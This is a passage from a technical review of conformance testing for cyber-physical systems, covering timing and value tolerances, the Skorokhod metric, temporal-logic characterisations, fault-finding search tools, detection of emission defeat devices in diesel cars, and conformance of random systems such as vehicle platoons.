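A pass would prove conformance only if the test suite were exhaustive, and neither the 2016 nor the 2018 paper achieves that.

One obstacle is that the test algorithm checks only that every sample of the implementation has a partner in the specification, not the reverse. An implementation that leaves out a pulse shorter than τ can therefore pass.

Another obstacle is that the samples do not show what happens between them. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi conjectured that stricter limits of τ − p/2 for time and ε − Δp/2 for value would solve this, where p is the sampling period and Δp/2 is the margin for half that period. Araujo and colleagues repeated the conjecture in 2018, still without a proof, but their supporting observation now subtracts the half-period margin twice. The argument also assumes a bound on how fast the implementation changes, which a tester who sees only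 inputs and outputs does not have.

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi propose running the test with both sets of limits. If the conjecture is right, a system that fails under the wide limits does not conform, and one that passes under the strict limits conforms, but only for the tested inputs. If a system passes under the wide limits but fails under the strict ones, its conformance remains undecided.

### Events in the wrong order

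Even a system that does conform may behave in a way that an engineer would reject. In this example the two outputs contain the same pulses in opposite order and are 0 at all other times:

| Time (s) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Implementation | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

At τ = 0.2, each pulse pairs with the equal pulse 0.2 seconds away, and each 0 pairs with the 0 at the same time. All paired values are equal, so the outputs are close for any ε. The 2015 tool uses strict inequalities, so it would need a τ slightly above 0.2. If the pulses are commands to accelerate a stationary vehicle, the specification moves it forwards and the implementation moves it backwards. The original relation of Abbas and colleagues, which compares jump counts, would reject these pairs if each pulse began and ended with a jump.

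Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a measure that does preserve order, the Skorokhod metric. It compares two outputs x and y after stretching and compressing the time axis of one of them. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that assigns each time in x to a time in y. The distance between the outputs is the smallest value (strictly, the infimum), over all retimings, of

max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ ).

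When the pulses are joined by straight lines, this distance is at least 1. To get below 1, a retiming would have to match the specification's +1 to a time when the implementation is positive, and the later −1 to a time when the implementation is negative. But the implementation is negative first and positive afterwards, and a retiming cannot reverse that order.

Because order is preserved, timing requirements carry over in a simple form. Suppose the specification always answers a request after 1 to 3 seconds. If the distance is below 0.1, the implementation answers after 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, since the request and the answer can each move by up to 0.1 seconds.

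The metric is also practical to compute. Deshmukh and colleagues compare each piece of one curve only with the pieces inside a sliding window on the other, so computation time grows linearly with the length of the recording. However, the window can lead to an overestimate of the distance, and sampling requires an error margin here too. Deshmukh and colleagues accept that the weaker guarantees of (τ,ε)-closeness are the best available for implementations that do not preserve order. Araujo and colleagues note that Caspi and Benveniste questioned the metric for unstable systems and for systems with several inputs.

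### Which properties carry over

In *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance*, Gazda and Mousavi (2020) show what a property proved about a specification implies for a conforming implementation. They consider properties in Metric Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements such as "p holds at some time between a and b" or "p holds at every time between a and b". Since conformance allows deviations, the implementation satisfies only a relaxed version of each property. A condition on values loosens by ε, so "above 20 degrees" becomes "above 20 − ε degrees".

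For time, they give two ways to relax a property. The simpler one belongs to a one-way relation they call hybrid refinement, in which every point of one output needs a partner in the other but not the reverse. It leaves the time intervals as they are, and each basic condition need only hold at some moment within τ of the required time. For two-way conformance they change the intervals instead:

- "p holds at time c" becomes "loosened p holds at some time between c − τ and c + τ".
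- "p holds at every time between a and b" becomes "loosened p holds at every time between a + τ and b − τ".

If τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and the specification stays above 20 degrees from 2 to 4 seconds, the rule for conformance guarantees that the implementation stays above 19.5 degrees from 2.1 to 3.9 seconds. The rule for refinement guarantees only that the temperature is above 19.5 degrees at some moment within 0.1 seconds of every instant, so it may briefly drop lower.

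Gazda and Mousavi state that these rules characterise the two relations exactly, meaning that a conforming implementation satisfies the relaxed form of every property of the specification, and a non-conforming one violates the relaxed form of at least one. Such a violated property is easy to construct. If the specification has the value 7 at time 3 and the implementation has no partner for that point, then "the value is 7 at time 3" is true of the specification, but its relaxed form is false of the implementation. The violated property gives the engineer a short description of the fault.

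Gazda and Mousavi also examined an earlier set of rules by Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, which widens time windows by 2τ on each side, and concluded that it is too lax to characterise conformance. In their counterexample, two outputs are true or false at each sample, and the sampling period is slightly less than τ. One output is true only at the second and third samples, and the other only at the fourth. The nearest match for the first output's second sample is two periods away, almost 2τ, so the outputs do not conform. Yet each output satisfies the relaxed version of every property that the other satisfies.

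The tighter rule for conformance relaxes a property too little when the property depends on order. The specification with the swapped pulses has the property "the output is +1 at time 1.0, and −1 exactly 0.2 seconds later". With τ = 0.2, Gazda and Mousavi's rule relaxes this to "at some time between 0.8 and 1.2 the output is roughly +1, and within the next 0.4 seconds it is roughly −1". The implementation reaches +1 at time 1.2 and never returns to −1, so it violates the relaxed property even though it conforms. The published proof covers basic conditions and the temporal operators but not "and", which is where the rule fails in this example.

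The rule for refinement handles the example correctly, because it requires only a +1 within 0.2 seconds of time 1.0 and a −1 within 0.2 seconds of time 1.2, in either order. The older rules also allow it, at a τ slightly above 0.2, because their wider window lets the "later" pulse come first. An engineer who needs to preserve the order must use a stricter relation, such as one based on the Skorokhod metric.

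## 2018 to 2025: testing vehicle controllers, emissions and random behaviour

Passing a conformance test shows only that the system conformed on the inputs tried, so the faults a test suite can find depend on its inputs. In 2018 and 2019, Mousavi and his co-authors published two methods of searching for inputs that reveal faults, and tried each on one automotive system and one electronic circuit. They also used conformance to look for cheating in emission tests, and later extended it to vehicles whose behaviour is partly random.

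### Searching for inputs that reveal faults

In *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues (2018) worked on falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its specification, which here is a temporal logic formula rather than a second model. Robustness measures how far an output is from violating the formula. If a car must stay below 120 km/h, a run that peaks at 112 has a robustness of 8, and one that peaks at 123 has a robustness of −3. To find a violation, a program looks for the input with the lowest robustness.

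S-TaLiRo, an existing Matlab toolbox, does this by simulated annealing:

1. Start with a random input, described by its values at a number of control points, and interpolate between them.
2. Change the input at random and simulate the system again.
3. Keep the new input if its robustness is lower. If it is higher by Δ, keep the new input with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a setting that the program adjusts as it goes. Accepting some worse inputs lets the search escape from local minima.
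4. Stop when the robustness is negative or the simulations run out.

While testing a soccer wheelchair, the team had noticed two weaknesses in S-TaLiRo's search. First, in step 2, S-TaLiRo picks one direction for all control points of all inputs, and can move along it only until the first of them reaches its limit. If the throttle is at 50 per cent and the brake at 1 per cent, a step that lowers both equally can lower the throttle by only 1 percentage point. With hundreds of control points, some value is almost always close to its limit, so the search hardly moves. Aerts and colleagues gave each input its own direction and distance. Second, the user fixes the number of control points, which limits how fast an input can change, so they added an outer annealing loop that varies this number.

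The automotive system was an automatic transmission, with the throttle as input and the car's speed and engine speed as outputs. One requirement was that the car never reaches 120 km/h and then 125 km/h within 10 time units. The team tested this requirement on a modified model, adding a second input with 210 control points that affects nothing. Using separate steps for each input raised the share of runs that found a violation in this model from 1 to 54 per cent. On the unmodified transmission, the success rate for the same requirement was 100 per cent with the outer loop, compared with 28 per cent when numbers of control points were tried at random. No version of the search found a violation of another requirement, but this does not prove that the transmission satisfies it.

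The circuit was a delta-sigma modulator, which converts analogue signals to digital ones. Its internal states must stay between −1 and 1, and violations become harder to find as the permitted input range shrinks. With inputs limited to ±0.20, separate steps alone succeeded in 1 per cent of runs, the outer loop alone in 16 per cent, and the two together in 100 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is not comparable with the others, because runs without the outer loop had 1,000 simulations each and runs with it had up to 40,000. The rise from 16 to 100 per cent is better evidence that the two changes work well together, because both sets of runs had the same simulation limit.

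Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective search for effective testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, returned to (τ,ε)-conformance between two models. Their tool, HyConf, has three objectives:

- Distance: for a fixed τ, maximise the conformance degree between the system's output and its ideal target, such as the actual and the desired height of a car's chassis.
- Coverage: steer the model into each of its modes as quickly as possible, then maximise the distance there.
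- Diversity: keep new inputs away from the points where earlier inputs changed abruptly.

The idea behind the first objective is that a system far from its target is in a difficult situation, where a faulty implementation is more likely to deviate from its specification. HyConf searches by simulated annealing or with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. HyConf builds each input one time step at a time, so it can miss a value that seems harmless at one step but would cause a failure ten steps later. It can also generate unrealistic inputs. Araujo and colleagues give the example of a wind that rises from 0 to 100 metres per second in a hundredth of a second.

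They tested HyConf on a car's pneumatic suspension and on a boost converter like the one in the 2015 experiment. They inserted 105 faults into the first and 82 into the second, and counted how many each method detected:

| Method | Suspension (of 105) | Boost converter (of 82) |
|---|---|---|
| HyConf, genetic, all three objectives | 94 | 71 |
| HyConf, genetic, without diversity | 85 | 64 |
| HyConf, genetic, without coverage | 70 | 59 |
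| S-TaLiRo, genetic | 80 | 62 |
| Random inputs | 61 | 43 |

Coverage contributes the most, since without it HyConf finds fewer faults than S-TaLiRo. But coverage requires the user to describe the system's modes, whereas S-TaLiRo treats the system as a black box, so part of HyConf's advantage comes from this extra information. Both models are small, with four modes each, and nobody checked whether the inserted faults resemble real ones.

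### Doping and clean behaviour

Software can also contain hidden behaviour that its maker put there on purpose. The diesel scandal of 2015 revealed that millions of cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the official test but not on the road. Dimitrova, Gazda and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this doping, which they define as a deliberate change to a system's normal behaviour against the interests of its users or of society. Another example is a device that refuses chargers from other manufacturers.

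An independent tester has no specification of the emission software to compare the car with. The solution is to compare the car with itself. A system is clean if similar inputs always lead to similar outputs, so a car is suspect if a slightly different drive produces far more pollution. For a deterministic system H, the definition is roughly as follows:

for all inputs i₁ and i₂ and every time t, if i₁ and i₂ conform up to every time t′ ≤ t, then H(i₁) and H(i₂) conform up to time t.

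The inputs have tolerances τ_I and ε_I, and the outputs have τ_O and ε_O. When checking conformance "up to time t", the tester may ignore up to τ at the start and move the end by up to τ. Wider output tolerances make it easier for a system to count as clean, while wider input tolerances make it harder, because more pairs of drives then count as similar and have to produce similar emissions.

An earlier definition, robust cleanness, compared values only at equal times, which is equivalent to setting both τ_I and τ_O to 0. This is a problem when a person drives the car. The official cycle includes an acceleration of 0.94 metres per second squared, and a driver who starts it one second late is 3.4 km/h too slow until it ends. If the input tolerance is 2 km/h, the two drives no longer count as similar, and the car passes the test regardless of what it emits afterwards. With a τ_I of one second,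 the drives still count as similar and their emissions are compared.

Dimitrova and colleagues leave the choice of conformance relation open. (τ,ε)-conformance suits the inputs because it accepts the most pairs of inputs. For outputs recorded over time, they also allow Skorokhod conformance, since (τ,ε)-conformance would not detect emissions that rise and fall in the wrong order.

### The diesel study

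The team applied the definition to a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia on a roller test bench. An inexperienced driver drove three speed profiles. The first was the NEDC, the official European test cycle at the time. The second, PowerNEDC, has stronger accelerations in four places and differs from the NEDC by at most 10 km/h. The third, SineNEDC, adds a wave of 5 km/h to the NEDC speed. The only output was total nitrogen oxides, with a tolerance of 180 milligrams per kilometre.

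The driver strayed from the planned speeds by almost 10 km/h on the NEDC and by almost 16 km/h on SineNEDC. The table gives the smallest speed tolerance, in km/h, at which each modified drive counts as similar to the NEDC drive:

| Time tolerance (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerNEDC | 15.88 | 12.41 | 10.10 | 10.07 | 10.07 |
| SineNEDC | 16.17 | 14.24 | 12.91 | 11.67 | 11.37 |

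The car emitted three times as much nitrogen oxide on the SineNEDC drive as on the NEDC drive. The two drives count as similar under tolerances of 1 second and 15 km/h, so this difference in emissions means the car is not clean. Dimitrova and colleagues see strong indications of a defeat device, and argue that robust cleanness would have missed it.

That argument depends on the speed tolerance of 15 km/h. A tolerance of 17 km/h would have exposed the same difference without any allowance for time, and one of 14 km/h would have missed it even with the extra second. Both of these tolerances are also far above the 5 km/h difference between the planned profiles. The team also calculated the time tolerance needed for a given speed tolerance, but the results contradict the table. For SineNEDC, 4.05 seconds should be enough at 7 km/h, but the table lists 11.37 km/h as necessary even at 10 seconds.

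The evidence against the car is also limited because it comes from one drive of each profile. Constant speeding up and slowing down makes an engine work harder, which may explain some of the extra pollution. The definition can allow for this only through the output tolerance.

The journal version, *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020), describes new experiments with a controlled surrounding temperature and a car prepared as the official test requires. According to its introduction, these experiments gave much more decisive evidence.

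It also corrects a flaw in how the definition treats delays. Suppose all time tolerances are 1 second and the driver runs 1 second late. The emissions should then also come 1 second late. But they fail if they come 1.1 seconds late, which is only 0.1 seconds off, and pass if they come 1 second early, which is 2 seconds off. Biewer and colleagues therefore first shift the expected output to match the shift in the input, and only then apply the output tolerance, which can now be small. The tester has to supply the rule that links the two shifts, and a badly chosen rule can make a doped car look clean.

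They also added a logic called HyperSTL*, which can express the definition as a formula that a program can check on recorded drives. Ordinary temporal logic describes one run at a time, but cleanness is a hyperproperty, meaning that it involves several runs at once. HyperSTL* can refer to "every pair of runs" and has an operator that stores a moment in time, so a formula can compare the speed at 10.0 seconds in one drive with the speed at 10.8 seconds in another. They proved that a deterministic system satisfies the formula exactly when it is clean under (τ,ε)-conformance.

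### Systems that behave randomly

In a platoon, a convoy of cars in which automated followers adjust to a human driver in front, the cars exchange data by radio. Congestion on the network delays messages at random, so the same test can give a different output each time. Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati (2025), in *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the output value at each moment with a probability distribution. Two such outputs y₁ and y₂ are close if

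for every time t there is a time s with |t − s| ≤ τ and d(y₁(t), y₂(s)) ≤ ε,

and the same holds with y₁ and y₂ exchanged. This is the structure of (τ,ε)-conformance with a new distance:

d(f, g) = ½ ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Araujo and colleagues call it the Hellinger distance, but the formula they print is the square of that distance, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ is 0.12 when their means are σ apart and 0.39, more than twice as much, when their means are 2σ apart. An engineer therefore cannot add up the ε values of successive refinements with this distance, although the 2016 relation allows it.

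Their program checks closeness in four steps:

1. For each time t, run the first system about 50 times with the same input and fit a distribution to the outputs at t.
2. Do the same for the second system at the times from t − τ to t + τ.
3. Report a failure if none of these distributions is within ε of the first one.
4. Exchange the two systems and repeat.

Comparing each moment separately ignores how the moments in a run are connected. For example, one car might accelerate steadily at either +0.3 or −0.3 metres per second squared, each in half of its runs, while another jumps between the two values at random. Their accelerations have the same distribution at any given moment, so the cars conform, although a passenger would notice the difference at once.

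Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, had instead compared whole runs. They give both systems the same input, measure the distance between the two outputs, and require that it is usually small:

Prob(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of pairs must be within ε. Qin and colleagues argue against comparing distributions at all. If one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 0.01, the outputs are almost equal but the distributions do not overlap. This objection applies to the 2025 relation, which gives such a pair the maximum distance of 1. For systems without randomness, the relation therefore allows no error in value, so it does not include ordinary (τ,ε)-conformance as a special case.

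Their other objection is that two systems can have identical distributions while individual pairs of runs are far apart. This can also be a problem for their own relation, under which an exact copy of a very noisy system may fail to conform to the original. Under the 2025 relation, an exact copy always conforms, apart from sampling error.

The relation of Qin and colleagues has stronger mathematical backing than that of Araujo and colleagues, who prove no comparable results. If a tester measures the distances for 99 independent pairs of runs, a new pair will stay within the 95th smallest distance with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Qin and colleagues also prove that requirements carry over from one system to the other. If the first system meets a requirement with a probability of 95 per cent and δ is 0.05, the second meets a slightly relaxed version with a probability of at least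 90 per cent.

### The platoon experiment

Araujo and colleagues compared the two relations on a Simulink model of five vehicles on a straight road, taken from a 2020 study of connected driving by Araujo, Hoenselaar, Mousavi and Vinel. The input was the lead car's acceleration, and the output was the followers' acceleration. They inserted 100 faults, such as noise, delays, lost packets and swapped operators. By their count, 90 of these should fail the test and 10 are small enough to pass. They also added spikes, oscillations and overshoots to correct outputs by hand.

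| Test | Detected, 2025 relation | Detected, baseline | False alarms, 2025 relation | False alarms, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults, random inputs | 71 | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Inserted faults, simulated annealing | 81 | 77 | 0 | 6 |
| Inserted faults, genetic search | 85 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| Spikes | 82 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillations | 88 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Overshoots | 60 | 56 | 0 | 0 |

The new relation never does worse than the baseline, but apart from spikes its lead in detection is small. Four of the six extra faults it detected under genetic search were noise faults, which tend to cause short bursts of deviation. Araujo and colleagues call the differences significant without reporting a statistical test. An apparent error also distorts the comparison for simulated annealing. They list 23 missed faults for the baseline, which makes that row total 110 instead of 100. With 77 of 90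 faults detected, the baseline missed 13, and its detection rate was 0.86, not the published 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the new relation.

The baseline was also only one version of the relation by Qin and colleagues, which works with many distances. Araujo and colleagues chose the integral of the difference over the whole run, with a limit of 2.5. A spike of 3 metres per second squared that lasts half a second adds 1.5 and passes, while a steady difference of 0.3 over ten seconds adds 3 and fails. The experiment did not test two other distances that Qin and colleagues used, the largest difference at any moment, which would catch the spike, and the Skorokhod distance, which tolerates small delays.

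Whether an alarm counts as false depends on how the team defined a fault. Most of the false alarms came from small delays, which the team counted as harmless because they fell within the new relation's 1-second tolerance. The baseline had no time tolerance, so it was bound to do worse on these delays.

The limit on values is harder to justify. Experts had considered deviations of up to 0.5 metres per second squared acceptable, and Araujo and colleagues reused 0.5 as the limit for d, which has no unit. For normal distributions with equal spread, this allows the means to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations, so a noisier platoon may deviate more. The permitted difference is 0.24 metres per second squared if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 1.2 if it is 0.5.

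Araujo and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It has the same unit as the output, so the experts' limit would keep its meaning. With this distance, the new relation detected 71 spikes, down from 82, while the baseline detected 65. Much of the new relation's advantage on spikes therefore depends on the choice of distance and limit, not only on checking each moment separately.

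They acknowledge that they studied only one system and fitted normal distributions to its outputs. These matched their data best but could fit poorly elsewhere, for example if a follower brakes hard whenever a message is lost and barely brakes otherwise.
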